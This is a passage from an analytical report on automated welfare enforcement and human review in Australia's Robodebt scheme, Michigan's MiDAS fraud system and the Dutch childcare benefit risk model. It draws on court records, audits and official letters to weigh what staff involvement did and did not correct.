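Simpson worked for the department only from May to December 2015, so he could not say what happened under the later versions. But he was there during the pilots and the interim programme, when officers averaged people's income by hand. He describes officers who looked at individual cases, saw what was wrong and could do nothing about it. His account seriously weakens the idea that the scheme's errors came from a lack of human involvement.

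Colleen Taylor was one of several public servants who testified that the department had not taken their concerns seriously, according to The Canberra Times. InDaily's *Centrelink staffer and client last two witnesses at robodebt royal commission* (2023) reports that the department had disciplined another employee for raising customers' concerns. The Canberra Times also reported that Taren Preston, a social worker, noticed a change in attitudes towards people with debts when she returned from maternity leave after the rollout.

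The Commission also published anonymous submissions from staff. *More Robodebt frontline staff accounts posted ahead of Royal Commission's final report* (Johnson, 2023) reprints several of them. One former employee wrote that staff at their service centre had objected to averaging "from day one", and that managers had threatened them when they tried to take it further. Another, exhausted by talking to distressed people every day, "stopped questioning decisions that I knew were wrong". A third had seen a A$10,000 debt disappear in about 55 minutes while the woman who owed it stayed on the phone, saying she would kill herself.

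Nobody could cross-examine these writers, and most do not say which version of the scheme they worked on. The account of the A$10,000 debt is also hard to assess without the file. If it is accurate, someone in the department had the authority to cancel a debt very quickly, and used it because of the risk of suicide.

The most detailed account of targets under the later versions comes from the press. YourLifeChoices' *Robo-debt whistleblowers lift the lid on the controversial scheme* relays interviews that six former contract officers gave to another outlet. One said they had to finalise three reviews a day, or 15 a week, and that team leaders read out individual results at daily meetings. Another said people who missed their targets were "performance managed out". A photograph from one office showed a whiteboard with each staff member's name, the number of cases they had closed and how long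 they had taken.

The officers said the pressure led people to cut corners. One took cases that did not make sense to her team leader, but believed colleagues who needed the job would decide that a file looked all right and send it off. Another had 40 seconds between calls to finish her notes. A third said she had failed quality checks because she was too empathetic and her calls were too long. She had also been marked down for saying "I'm sorry they told you that" to people who had received wrong information, when the approved phrase was "I'm sorry that's what you heard". If her account is right, the department was checking the officers' work but assessing the wrong things.

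The department denied that it set individual targets. Its spokesman, Hank Jongen, said that staff were "not required to finalise a prescribed number of reviews each week" and that the numbers on the whiteboard were not debt targets. He rejected the claim that the department's management programme, BOOST, encouraged staff to take short cuts. He also said that labour-hire companies started "performance recovery plans" for their own employees who did not meet expectations.

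Both accounts could be partly true. A team leader or a labour-hire company can enforce a quota that isn't in any departmental policy, and contract workers who can easily lose their jobs will take it seriously. The officers also disagree about what counted towards the quota. One said it was 15 debts a week, while another said 15 finalisations, which would presumably have included reviews that found no debt. A quota of debts would have given officers a direct reason to find against people, whereas a quota of finalisations would have rewarded whichever outcome was quickest.

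Fifteen cases in a 38-hour week allows about two and a half hours for each. That is plenty of time to ring someone twice and average a yearly total, and may be enough to enter a set of payslips. But if the officer had written to an employer for records, the case could stay open for weeks and would not count towards the officer's tally until they arrived. Inexperience probably made this worse. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the short-term staff lacked the necessary expertise, and that the Commission heard evidence of Centrelink refusing to review debts without payslips or bank statements.

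### Budget targets and the refusal to change course

Senior managers also had targets. Karen Harfield, the general manager responsible for compliance, told the Commission that by about September 2016 she knew the department was averaging the income of more people than it had intended. When she suggested to Golightly that the problems needed a "major response", Golightly reacted angrily. Harfield said that senior staff resisted an overhaul because the budget required more reviews, and that she could not persuade Golightly to give up a determination to "deliver the numbers". The New Daily's *Top staff ‘resistant’ to Robodebt overhaul* adds that Harfield herself gave more priority at the time to getting people to respond online than to fixing averaging.

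The changes of 2017 and 2018 fit that priority. The phone calls, new website and extra staff made it easier for people to respond, which helped those who did. Ending averaging for everyone else would have put the savings at risk, because the department would have had to find payroll records for each person or drop their case.

*Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) notes that the Commission's report describes public servants who felt silenced when they raised concerns, some of whom left the service. Two of the Commission's recommendations address this. Recommendation 13.1 asks Services Australia, as the department is now called, for "genuine and receptive consultation with frontline staff" when it designs and introduces programmes (Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, 2023). Recommendation 13.2 calls for better ways for those staff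 to give feedback, and for managers to review it and respond.

These proposals are reasonable, but they probably would not have stopped Robodebt by themselves. Managers already knew what staff thought. Simpson's team had told them in 2015, and Collins had expressed reservations in 2014, when the scheme was still a proposal. Managers also had a savings figure to meet. Recommendations 15.5 and 15.6, which would make the agencies document the assumptions behind such figures and show them to the Department of Finance, may therefore matter just as much to frontline staff.

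### The November 2019 instruction

In September 2019, Manthorpe told a parliamentary inquiry that the department had carried out most of the Ombudsman's earlier recommendations, though people were still complaining about the scheme (*Inquiry into Centrelink's compliance program*, 2019). Two months later, the department dropped the rule that those recommendations had left in place.

On 19 November 2019 the department's compliance division emailed staff to say it would no longer raise debts based only on its own averaging of tax data. The New Daily's *‘Remarkable turnaround’* quotes the new approach to people who did not reply: "even if someone does not respond to these requests, we will seek more information". The department also said it would review existing debts and freeze recovery in the meantime. The Federal Court ruled against the practice the same year.

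The email restored much of what the department had abandoned in July 2015. Officers in 2018 already had the telephone numbers, training and legal power to look for better evidence. But as long as an average was enough to raise a debt, they could follow every procedure and still bill someone who owed nothing. The Royal Commission later found that averaging was inaccurate and inconsistent with the Social Security Act, and this applied as much to a debt raised after two careful phone calls as to one the software had issued alone.

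The minister responsible, Stuart Robert, said the change affected only a "small cohort" of people. Darren O'Donovan, an administrative law lecturer at La Trobe University, doubted this because the department could not say in February 2019 how many of its debts were based on averages. He was right, as the eventual total was about 433,000 people.

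## Fraud findings in Michigan's MiDAS with and without staff involvement

Michigan switched off its automated fraud findings in August 2015, more than four years before Australia stopped using income averaging. The Unemployment Insurance Agency then re-examined the findings of the previous two years. It reported separately on findings the software had made alone and those involving staff, so the two groups can be compared. Whether findings involving staff were more likely to stand depends on what the staff did.

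### From a wage record to a fraud finding

Under Michigan law, a claimant committed fraud only if an intentional and material false statement or omission caused an overpayment. Someone who made an honest mistake could still owe money but had not committed fraud. *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), an opinion by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in a lawsuit by five people accused of fraud, describes how the agency reached its findings.

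Claimants reported to the agency every two weeks by phone or online, while employers reported wages once a quarter. MiDAS compared these records and flagged possible fraud when a person had received both wages and benefits in the same quarter. Anyone who lost a job halfway through a quarter and then claimed benefits met this criterion. The agency asked employers to break down the quarter's pay by week. If an employer did not, the software spread the quarterly total evenly across the 13 weeks.

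The software then sent the claimant a questionnaire. For people who had chosen paperless correspondence, it posted the form to their online accounts and sent an email that asked them to check the account but did not mention fraud. Other people got a letter at their last known address. MiDAS went back six years, so some people had stopped receiving benefits long before and had no reason to check their accounts. The agency did not check whether their addresses were current, and MiDAS kept sending mail to addresses from which it had already been returned.

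David Vela described his own case to state legislators. According to the Michigan AFL-CIO newsletter article *Auditor General Hits Snyder on Screw-Ups in UI “Robofraud” & Veterans Home*, he received benefits in 2009, returned to work in 2010 and moved house in 2011. The agency later posted a notice to his unused online account. He first heard of the accusation when the agency began taking money from his wages to cover a bill of more than US$25,000. A judge eventually ruled in his favour. The newsletter dates the notice to 2012, before MiDAS went live, so either the date is wrong or the older system had the same weakness.

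Claimants who saw the questionnaire were asked two questions. The first was whether they had intentionally given false information to get benefits. The second, "Why do you believe you were entitled to benefits?", had eight possible answers. If a person chose "I needed the money", the software found intentional fraud, even if the person had answered no to the first question. It also found intentional fraud if a person said that someone else had filed their claim or reported for them, although a person whose relative had helped with the website could truthfully have said so. The court noted that the programming could not establish whether a claimant had meant to mislead the agency.

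Paperless claimants had 10 days to answer and others had 14, compared with 21 days in Robodebt's letters. If no answer arrived in time, the software recorded that the person had knowingly misled the agency. MiDAS therefore treated silence as proof of intent, not only as grounds for a debt as Robodebt did.

The claimant then received two notices with the same title and form number, but often with different case numbers. One explained why the agency believed it had overpaid the person. The other said the person had intentionally misled the agency, but gave no reasons, and neither notice referred to the other. A separate list gave the amount to repay and the penalty. The penalty was four times the overpayment for overpayments of US$500 or more, and double for smaller ones, or four times for a repeat finding. Interest was 1 per cent a month. If the person did not appeal within 30 days, the software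 sent a demand for payment, and the state could then take tax refunds and part of the person's wages.

One claim could lead to several such findings. Steve Gray, a University of Michigan law professor who ran a project helping unemployed workers, said in Michigan Public's *Michigan's unemployment system is an automated mess* that MiDAS might send someone five or six notices of ineligibility and then a fraud finding for each. This may help to explain why some bills were larger than a single repayment and penalty. Felicia Christian, an assistant teacher who had received US$2,500 in benefits, was told she owed nearly US$100,000, according to the news site Bridge Michigan. Repayment with a quadruple penalty would come to US$12,500. Administrative law judges later cleared her.

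### An employee's name on the file

The lead plaintiff in the federal case, Patti Jo Cahoo, collected benefits from January to June 2013. Her former employer objected that she had quit voluntarily. On 2 May 2014 an examiner with the username "robinson12" reviewed her file and opened a fraud case. The software posted the questionnaire to her online account, and she did not answer it.

More than a year later, on 27 May 2015, the agency found that she had committed fraud. It charged her US$7,095 for the overpayment and US$28,380 as a penalty. She alleged that she had not known about the questionnaire and had learned of the finding only months afterwards, though the court said her own testimony suggested she had at least some notice of the finding. A person had looked at the file, but the agency found fraud because she did not respond, not because that person had learned anything about her intentions.

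MiDAS recorded who or what had moved a case from one stage to the next. Kristine Kratz, an agency employee, testified that the word "batch" beside a stage meant the software had moved the case. Otherwise, an employee's name appeared there. The table shows what employees could do at each stage, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan.

| Stage | What the software did | What an employee could do instead |
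|---|---|---|
| Opening the case | Matched wages against benefits | Open a case, for example after an employer's objection |
| Asking the claimant | Generated the questionnaire | Nothing |
| Recording the answer | Logged an online reply or the lack of one | Type in a posted reply, or click to record that none had come |
| Deciding on fraud | Applied a decision tree, usually overnight | Apply the same decision tree |
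| Telling the claimant | Issued the notices | Nothing described |

An employee's name beside a decision therefore did not prove that anyone had investigated. The employee might have reached the same decision the software would have reached that night, using the same unanswered questionnaire. The five plaintiffs first claimed that the agency hardly ever used human review, but later argued instead that the review was cursory and that staff applied the decision trees by rote. Judge David Lawson did not settle how often that was true. He refused to allow a class action, partly because people's experiences had differed so much.

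Staff who dealt with claimants after a finding had even less room to correct it. Debra Singleton, who ran the department that collected overpayments, testified that she could not stop a collection. If callers asked her staff about the finding, the staff told them to hang up and call customer service, because agency policy did not allow transfers between its toll-free numbers. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan describes her testimony in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, a later opinion in the same case. Another unit prepared files so that the state could oppose cancelling these debts in bankruptcy. It had no procedure for checking whether the fraud findings were valid.

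### Why Michigan wanted less discretion and fewer staff

Before MiDAS, the agency's critics thought its staff found too little fraud. Michigan Public (2011) reported an estimate by the state's Auditor General that missed overpayments and fraud had cost taxpayers US$260 million, though the agency disputed the findings. Bridge Michigan gives a range of US$158 million to US$278 million over three years, and reports that auditors thought staff were too hesitant to accuse claimants. The agency also had to repay its recession debt to the federal government.

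CSG Government Solutions, the contractor that managed the project, took up this criticism and recommended automation to "reverse the Agency culture where staff is reluctant to render a determination of fraud". It said staff were reluctant because they saw such findings as too punitive. Their reluctance was understandable given the quadruple penalty. It may have protected some people who had made honest mistakes, but it may also have let some real fraud go. The auditors' concern about missed overpayments was legitimate, but an agency can recover an overpayment without accusing anyone of fraud.

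According to *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (Charette, 2018), one of the project's three aims was to cut operating costs by eliminating more than 400 workers, about a third of the agency's staff. Bridge Michigan reports that in 2013, the year MiDAS went live, Governor Rick Snyder signed a budget that cut more than 500. If both figures refer to the same workforce, of perhaps 1,200 people, the cut was closer to two-fifths than a third. Neither source gives the number of these workers who had investigated fraud, or the number who would have gone anyway as the recession eased. Michigan planned from the start to reduce its staff, whereas Australia's department had hoped only to avoid hiring more people.

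Estimates of the system's cost range from Charette's US$44.4 million to Bridge Michigan's US$52 million, and press reports from the time most often gave US$47 million. By the agency's own measures, the system soon paid off. In the system's first quarter, the agency recovered US$63 million in overpayments, up from US$31 million the quarter before. Charette says the number of people suspected of fraud rose fivefold. A state fund that received the penalties and interest grew from a little over US$3 million in 2011 to about US$155 million in 2016, according to Michigan Public, and the legislature used US$10 million of it to help balance the state budget.

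These sums rose whether or not the accusations were correct, so they were a poor measure of how well the system worked. Gray worried that the agency was producing more findings to draw more federal money, but he offered no proof. Managers who looked only at the money would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

### Missing and unread records

Some findings were wrong because the software did not have the claimant's records. The Detroit Free Press obtained internal reports and appeal decisions that point to a fault in moving data from the agency's 30-year-old mainframe into MiDAS. According to the newspaper's article, which Government Technology republished as *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, some of the data was lost or corrupted and could no longer be reproduced even through the old system. The agency would neither confirm nor deny a problem.

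Robert Kester, a landscaping worker, accurately reported that he had quit his job in August 2013, but the agency accused him of fraud. At his hearing in April 2014, the agency's representative confirmed that he had made the report and conceded that there was no fraud. The judge blamed "a glitch in the agency's new MiDAS system". Nathan Gazza of Marquette had faxed in a form, which went into a separate store of scanned documents that MiDAS could not read. A judge reversed the finding against him in January 2015.

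An employee could have prevented the second mistake by opening the scanned fax. The lost records were harder to deal with. CSG reported in May 2014 that two staff members were handling old cases about earned income, and that the source documents were often "no longer available to support the issue that exists on the claim". By September, tasks left over from the old system made up a third of the agency's workload. If the documents no longer existed, an employee would have needed to contact the claimant or the employer.

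The data fault, which the Free Press presented as an explanation for the 93 per cent error rate, can be at most part of the explanation. It does not explain why the agency treated an unanswered questionnaire as fraud, and lost records were not among the reasons the agency later listed for reversing findings in which staff had taken part. The closest reason on the list, information that had reached the file after the decision, accounted for 7.5 per cent of those reversals. The agency did not publish a similar list for the fully automated cases, where the fault may have mattered more.

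### The Auditor General's reports of 2016

By 2016, the auditors who had earlier pressed the agency to catch more fraud were criticising how it did so. The Michigan Auditor General's *Archive 2016* lists a February audit of MiDAS and an April audit of services to claimants.

The February audit found that judges upheld the agency in 8 per cent of appeals against fraud findings, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency’s computer failed* (2016). Critics have quoted this figure ever since. The other 92 per cent included cases that judges had modified or sent back to the agency, so the Michigan AFL-CIO went too far when it concluded that a computer had falsely convicted innocent workers 92 per cent of the time. The figures also covered only people who appealed, who were probably more likely than others to have a good case.

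The agency also lost most appeals that did not involve fraud, with judges upholding it in just 21 per cent of them. The audit also found a backlog of appeals that peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015. The agency said it generally agreed with the findings and had carried out or begun most of the recommendations.

In the April audit, the auditors said the agency needed to do more "to obtain and/or consider supporting information" before deciding that a claimant had given false information, and to tell claimants the facts and reasons behind the accusation. They gave this finding their most serious rating. They also found that the agency had handled returned mail poorly, a problem they had raised in a July 2015 memorandum. Having an employee make the decision would fix these problems only if the employee also gathered evidence and made sure the claimant knew about the accusation.

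### What the re-examination found

The agency first reviewed cases that MiDAS had decided alone, more than 20,000 of them in 2016. That December, the public learned that 93 per cent of the findings had been wrong (Associated Press, 2017). Sander Levin, a Democratic congressman from Michigan, pressed the state to review the rest, and in January 2017 the state announced that it was doing so. *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) gives the original size of this second group as 30,000 cases, of which staff had already reviewed about 7,000.

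The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency published the final results that August in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The table lists them alongside the two earlier counts.

| Results published | Software alone | Staff involved |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | More than 20,000 reviewed, 93% reversed | None given |
| May 2017 | None new | 14,454 of about 28,000 reviewed, 47.5% reversed |
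| August 2017 | 40,195 reviewed, 85% reversed | 22,589 reviewed, 44% reversed |

The August percentages imply that about 34,000 of the automated findings and 10,000 of the others were reversed, or roughly 70 per cent of the 62,784 findings reviewed. The agency left out another 4,955 cases that had already gone through appeals. It said the cases concerned 49,910 people, some of whom had more than one.

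Between May and August, the number of automated findings almost doubled, the number with staff involvement fell by more than 5,000, and the total grew by about 13,000. The agency did not explain why. It may have found more cases, or decided that software had made some decisions it had first credited to staff. The growth in automated findings probably explains why their reversal rate fell. If the final count includes all of the first 20,000 findings, the agency must have reversed only about three-quarters of those it added later.

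The August count conflicts more sharply with an estimate the agency made in connection with the first federal lawsuit over the findings. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, the agency estimated that only about 14.8 per cent of findings might have resulted from "auto-adjudication". In the August count, the software had decided 64 per cent of the findings reviewed. The agency may have used a narrow definition for the lower figure, such as cases that no employee had handled at any stage. That definition would exclude a finding like Cahoo's, because an examiner had opened the case. The August figures are the better ones to use because the statement explains more clearly who made the decision, but nobody outside the agency can easily check how it separated the software's decisions from those of staff.

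The agency's descriptions of the second group also vary. In January 2017 it said these cases had included "involvement by agency staff and contact with the claimant". By May it was describing them as having "some level of staff involvement", and in August it said the computer had started the cases and then referred them to an investigator. The figures do not show how many of the 22,589 cases an employee actually investigated.

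### Why the findings with staff involvement held up better

The agency reversed 85 per cent of the automated findings and 44 per cent of those with staff involvement. The two groups of cases differed in other ways, so staff cannot safely be credited with preventing about half of the errors.

The agency did not assign cases to software or staff at random. The US Department of Labor, which oversees state unemployment programmes, found that most of the fraud cases it examined had ended in an automatic decision because the claimant had not returned the questionnaire. Cases in which the claimant did reply, or the employer had written in, probably went to an employee more often. Those files would have held more evidence, and a finding backed by evidence is more likely to be upheld on review, whether software or staff made it.

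The reviewers also overturned every finding that rested only on a failure to reply. This was fair, since silence is not evidence of intent, but it raised the reversal rate wherever such findings were common. Suppose that two-thirds of the automated findings rested on silence, and that the reviewers reversed all of those and half of the rest. The overall reversal rate would be 83 per cent, close to the real one, even though the automated findings with some other basis were reversed about as often as those with staff involvement.

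One rule caused most of the reversals in the second group. In May 2017 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stated its reasons for overturning 6,872 findings. In 72 per cent of them, or about 4,950 cases, the reason was that it had averaged wages over a quarter. It had reviewed roughly 9,500 other findings by then and reversed about 1,900 of them, or one in five. Averaging was the agency's own practice until the Department of Labor disallowed it, so the staff seem to have made fewer mistakes of their own than the headline rate suggests.

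More contact with claimants would have prevented some of the other errors. In 15 per cent of the reversals, or about 1,000 cases, the agency reached the claimant during the review and learned something new. An examiner who had tried harder to reach the claimant the first time might have learned it sooner. In 5 per cent of the reversals, the agency decided that it had not overpaid the person, which should have ruled out fraud from the start.

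A reversal did not always mean the person owed nothing. In its August statement, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency said that in most of the reversed cases people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not meant to commit fraud. Treating these cases as fraud was a serious error, because the penalty was four times the overpayment, but it was a different error from billing someone who was paid correctly. The statement covers findings made with and without staff involvement, and more than three-quarters of the reversals came from automated findings. The agency's description may be less accurate for findings with staff involvement, because most of the reversals in that group involved averaged wages.

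The agency was also judging its own work while being sued over it. It had reason to uphold findings, because each reversal could mean a refund, and reason to reverse them, because the federal government had rejected two of its main methods. By August 2017 it was refunding more than US$20.8 million. No independent body appears to have re-examined a sample of the cases.

Staff probably caught some errors, particularly when they had a claimant's answer or could speak to an employer. But an examiner's involvement may have made no difference for someone who had lost a job mid-quarter and whose employer had reported only a total.

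### Staff decisions after August 2015

Sharon Moffet-Massey, the agency's director from April 2014, said she ordered the automated findings to stop because staff had told her the system was finding fraud too often. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who headed the group responsible for policies and procedures, testified that he had advised against using the decision trees for fraud and that his advice "went unheeded". It is unclear from the record whether he advised Moffet-Massey or her predecessor. Both were defendants when they testified and had reason to present their own conduct favorably. Charette instead attributes the halt to federal pressure and a lawsuit, though these and the staff warnings may all have contributed.

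The agency made the change without admitting that the automated findings had been unlawful. In September 2015 a Department of Labor official told Moffet-Massey that every fraud finding required a complete investigation and that an automated system could not make such a finding. She replied that her staff had spent "countless hours" going through the manuals without finding any such limit. That November the department formally concluded that the agency had broken federal law in several ways, including by deciding that people had lied when no staff member had assessed their credibility or intent.

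The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency said in *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) that since August 2015 trained staff had investigated, reviewed and decided every fraud case, and had contacted the claimant or employer for more information "if needed". It also said that in a settlement in early 2017 it had agreed to keep sending fraud findings by post as well as email, and to obtain wage records it could tie to a particular week. The weekly records mattered most for the quality of review, because an examiner who has them does not need to rely on average wages.

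Lawyers for claimants doubted that the new review was real. In Michigan Public's *Rep. Levin* (2016), John Philo of the Sugar Law Center, a Detroit organisation that represented people accused of fraud, said that the agency "continues to auto-adjudicate fraud cases". He said he had seen dozens of hearings at which the employee who had signed off on a finding told the judge there was no basis for it and dropped the case. Philo was suing the agency, and he saw only cases that people had appealed. But if his account is accurate, these employees could recognise a bad finding and had approved it anyway. He did not explain whether they lacked the time, evidence or permission to reject it.

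The same article describes Blanche Jackson of Detroit, whom the agency accused in 2016, after the change. She appealed and won, and then received a bill for US$4,000.

Staff review was still required when the COVID-19 pandemic began, and by then Gray, the professor who had criticised MiDAS, was running the agency. Bridge Michigan reported in 2020 that, as late as that March, claimants could still face a fraud accusation for choosing "I needed the money". The system then flagged about 540,000 of 1.7 million claims as possible fraud, and the agency stopped payments while it checked them. Gray said the agency had acted on police information about criminals using stolen identities, which is a different problem from claimants misreporting their wages. He also acknowledged that MiDAS raised too many eligibility questions that only staff could resolve. In April, the agency decided only 20 per cent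 of about 37,000 cases with such questions within three weeks, compared with 74 per cent over the previous five years.

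## The Dutch risk model and the officials who checked its selections

In the Netherlands, an official had always decided the cases that the risk classification model selected, whereas Michigan put its staff back in charge of fraud findings in August 2015. The Dutch model could delay a payment, but only an official could reduce or stop a benefit, and the rules made it easy to do so when paperwork was incomplete.

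The benefits office (now Dienst Toeslagen), which was part of the tax authority at the time, used the model for childcare and rent benefits. It ran the model every month from April 2013 to November 2019, then stopped because it needed the staff to handle a growing number of objections and complaints. In July 2020 it abandoned the model because the model did not comply with European privacy law.

### How an application got its score

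Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter from the finance ministry to parliament, describes the model. Once a month, the office's payment system drafted decisions on new applications and on changes to existing ones. Before paying, the office ran these drafts through the model, which scored each one from 0 to 1 for the risk that it contained an error. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90 per cent of applications scored below 0.2.

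The score combined a few dozen indicators. For childcare benefit, these included the type of care, the distance between the home and the childcare address, income, existing benefit debts, the number of children and whether the applicant had a partner. Data analysts and enforcement staff chose which indicators to try based on past experience, according to another letter to the Tweede Kamer (2021), the lower house of parliament. The software then compared thousands of applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect and calculated how well each indicator separated the two.

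If incorrect applications more often involved a long journey to the childminder, for example, the software might set a threshold at 10 kilometres and raise the score of anyone who travelled farther. A parent who paid only a small share of the childcare costs often got a much higher score. These were correlations, so a parent could match several and still have a correct application.

The first training examples came mostly from applications that officials had checked by hand before the model existed. Later, the office added the results of checks that the model had prompted, along with some applications picked at random. It retrained the model from time to time.

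One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. People with both Dutch and another nationality counted as Dutch. The ministry says the indicator was included because a criminal group had recently brought people from Bulgaria to register at Dutch addresses and then claimed benefits in their names, and because staff had found more mistakes in applications from foreign nationals. Not being Dutch raised the score, though never enough by itself to get someone selected. As the office added more examples of correct applications from foreign nationals, the indicator lost its predictive value. The office removed it for childcare benefit in October 2018 and for rent benefit after April 2019.

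A second indicator measured how long ago a person had received a Dutch citizen service number, to show how long they had been in the country. The Ministry of Finance drew attention to the indicator's link with nationality only in April 2022, in *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022). Unlike the first indicator, this one could presumably also affect immigrants who had become Dutch citizens.

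In late 2019 the office looked at the applicants with the 1,000 highest childcare scores. Many lived in cities, did not have Dutch nationality, had no partner and had a family income below €20,000. They also tended to have several children in childcare for many hours, far from home. The ministry points out that people on low incomes receive the largest benefits, which explains part of the pattern, but it could not rule out bias.

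### What reached the official's desk

The office set the number of cases according to how many its staff could handle. When few officials were available, they received only the applications with the highest scores. In Robodebt, by contrast, the letters went out first and the extra staff came later.

Sources disagree about how many applications officials received. According to *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (2020), by the data protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, they received the 100 with the highest scores. *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), by the benefits office, Dienst Toeslagen, counts about 26,000 childcare applications and 67,000 rent applications over the model's lifetime. The childcare applications alone average about 325 a month, so a monthly figure of 100 cannot be right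 for the whole period. It may describe a particular month or a minimum.

Neither the ministry's letters nor the 2024 study reports how long officials spent on each case, so it is unclear whether they were rushed. But the office matched the number of cases to its staff, so lack of time is a less likely explanation for any poor checks than it was in Australia.

The official compared the application with the legal requirements for the benefit. Sometimes the official checked a few details without contacting the applicant. Otherwise the official could phone, send a letter asking for evidence or invite the person to a counter. People with a new application received nothing until the check was over, which could take several months. People who had asked for an increase kept getting the old amount.

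The Ministerie van Financiën says in its 2021 letter that these officials knew neither the reason for the selection nor the score. It qualifies this in its 2022 letter, explaining that a separate screening team, which assessed reports of suspected abuse, added risk scores to its assessments and could pass the information to the officials who did manual checks. Some of these officials may therefore have known that a person had scored high, but they could not tell from the score what to look for.

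### When the papers were incomplete

For its 2024 study, Dienst Toeslagen had staff review 2,400 old files, half of which the model had selected. It compared the childcare files with those of people the office had checked only because they received a large benefit. The table gives the childcare results.

| What happened in the childcare files | Selected by the model | Selected for a large benefit |
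|---|---|---|
| Official sent a letter asking for information | 448 of 600 | 499 of 600 |
| Applicant sent no reply or an incomplete one | 221 of 448 | 197 of 499 |
| Official then sent a reminder | 71 of 221 | 14 of 197 |
| Official phoned the applicant or someone else, such as the childcare provider | 96 of 600 | 77 of 600 |
| Official marked the applicant for manual checks in future | 233 of 600 | 186 of 600 |

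In 100 model-selected files where the official had stopped the childcare benefit, 92 applicants had received a letter asking for information. Of these, 88 had not replied fully, and only six of those 88 got a reminder. The study deliberately included equal numbers of files with different outcomes, such as stopped, reduced and increased benefits, so its figures are not averages for everyone the model selected.

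The law required an official to ask for the missing information, send a reminder if it did not come, and wait for the new deadline to pass before stopping the benefit. In some work processes, the office instead sent a "stop-reminder" letter, which reminded the person and stopped the benefit at the same time. Missing evidence was enough to end the benefit, so the Dutch official did not need to conclude anything about the person's honesty, whereas the agency in Michigan took silence as proof of fraud.

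The Ministerie van Financiën admits that the office also wrongly corrected the benefits of some people who did reply, after losing their documents or failing to record them properly. An official might therefore see an incomplete file even though the parent had sent everything.

In almost all the letters, the office clearly stated which information it wanted. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), by contrast, reports that parents who asked what was missing or wrong often got no answer, but it describes the scandal as a whole, and many of the victims never went through this particular check. Even a parent who received a clear request for a contract and receipts could not learn from it what the office suspected, because the official who sent it did not know.

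### Looking for a defect without a reason

In this invented example, a single mother with two young children lives in a city and earns €19,000 a year. She finds a job with longer hours and asks for more childcare benefit. Her childminder lives 12 kilometres away. Her income, the hours, the number of children and the distance all raise her score, and the model selects her application.

The official who opens the file sees a request for more hours. The official has no specific doubt to settle, so asks for the childcare contract and proof that the mother has paid her share of the costs. She sends the contract and every receipt except the one for March, when she paid €70 in cash. Under the strict reading of the law that the office used until the end of 2019, the official can stop the benefit and reclaim past payments.

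The March receipt has nothing to do with her score. If the official had known that the distance had raised the score, the obvious question would have been whether the children really went to a childminder so far away. A phone call to the childminder could have settled that in her favour. Without knowing what had raised the score, the official could only check whether the file met every requirement, and the more documents an official asks for, the more likely it is that one will be missing or defective.

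Real parents lost benefits over similar problems. Amnesty International mentions a missing signature on a childcare contract and a late or incomplete payment of the parent's share. The ministry confirmed in a 2022 letter that an official could stop and reclaim childcare benefit because some information was missing or the parent had not paid a small part of the contribution.

Telling officials why the model had selected someone would not have been enough. The ministry's 2022 analysis found that selected people differed from other recipients on many indicators at once, so changing one characteristic would probably have left most of them in the highest-risk group. An explanation for the mother's score might have read "low income, single, two children, many hours, 12 kilometres", which, apart from the distance, mostly describes why she needs childcare benefit.

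The benefits office seems to have understood the problem later. In 2021 it tested a replacement on 500 rent benefit applications. The replacement looked for specific oddities, such as a rent that had changed three times in quick succession, which might mean the applicant did not know which figure to enter. The official knew why an application had been selected and told the applicant.

The missing reason could also have distorted the model. If the official stopped the mother's benefit, her application could become a training example of an incorrect application. The model would then give more weight to characteristics like hers, even though the only problem was a receipt. The more often officials found paperwork defects in the files of poor single parents, the better the model would appear at finding incorrect applications.

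This did not happen with every indicator. The random applications gave the office some examples the model had not chosen, and the nationality indicator weakened as correct applications came in. But officials judged the random applications by the same strict rules, so a harmless defect could count as an error in those too.

Officials reduced or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70 per cent of the cases the model selected. A thorough search for defects would have found some in many files, whoever had selected them, so this rate is weak evidence that the model worked, though the office could take it as such. Officials left the benefit alone or even raised it in at least 30 per cent of cases, so they were not automatically confirming the model's selections. A parent could pass the check with a complete file but might fail it because of a harmless gap in the papers.

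Amnesty adds that the tax authority had to recover enough money from alleged fraudsters to cover the cost of its fraud detection, which Amnesty calls a perverse incentive. Because this incentive concerns the organisation's budget, it is weaker evidence of what motivated individual officials than the staff rankings that Craig Simpson described in Australia.

### The fraud register and the 1x1 mark

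The tax authority also kept a register of suspected fraud, the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV). The model calculated a new score each month from an application, whereas the register stored signals that staff had entered about people, which could stay on a person's record for years. *Unsafe Social Welfare Systems*, by Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe, summarises an investigation of the register by the accounting firm PwC.

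Several divisions could add and change signals, and each followed its own procedures. An official who opened an entry could not easily tell who had made it or acted on it. The authority also kept a monitoring list of people it suspected of fraud or gross negligence. Risk models picked out any new signal about a person on the list and sent it to an official for a manual check. People stayed on the list for 4.8 years on average.

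So the official got a case because someone had already suspected the applicant, perhaps years earlier. More checks gave the authority more chances to find something wrong, and one mistaken suspicion could lead to another. Enbergs and colleagues say the authority also used data from the list to train and test risk models until 2019. They do not say whether these included the risk classification model, and the ministry's description of how that model was trained does not mention the list.

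The "1x1" mark was a ticked box on a case. According to Enbergs and colleagues, people who had unknowingly submitted a faulty tax return got the mark by default, before any official had assessed them. It was supposed to mean that the case needed further review. But staff at the national debt collection centre believed it meant proven fraud and refused these people a payment plan based on what they could afford.

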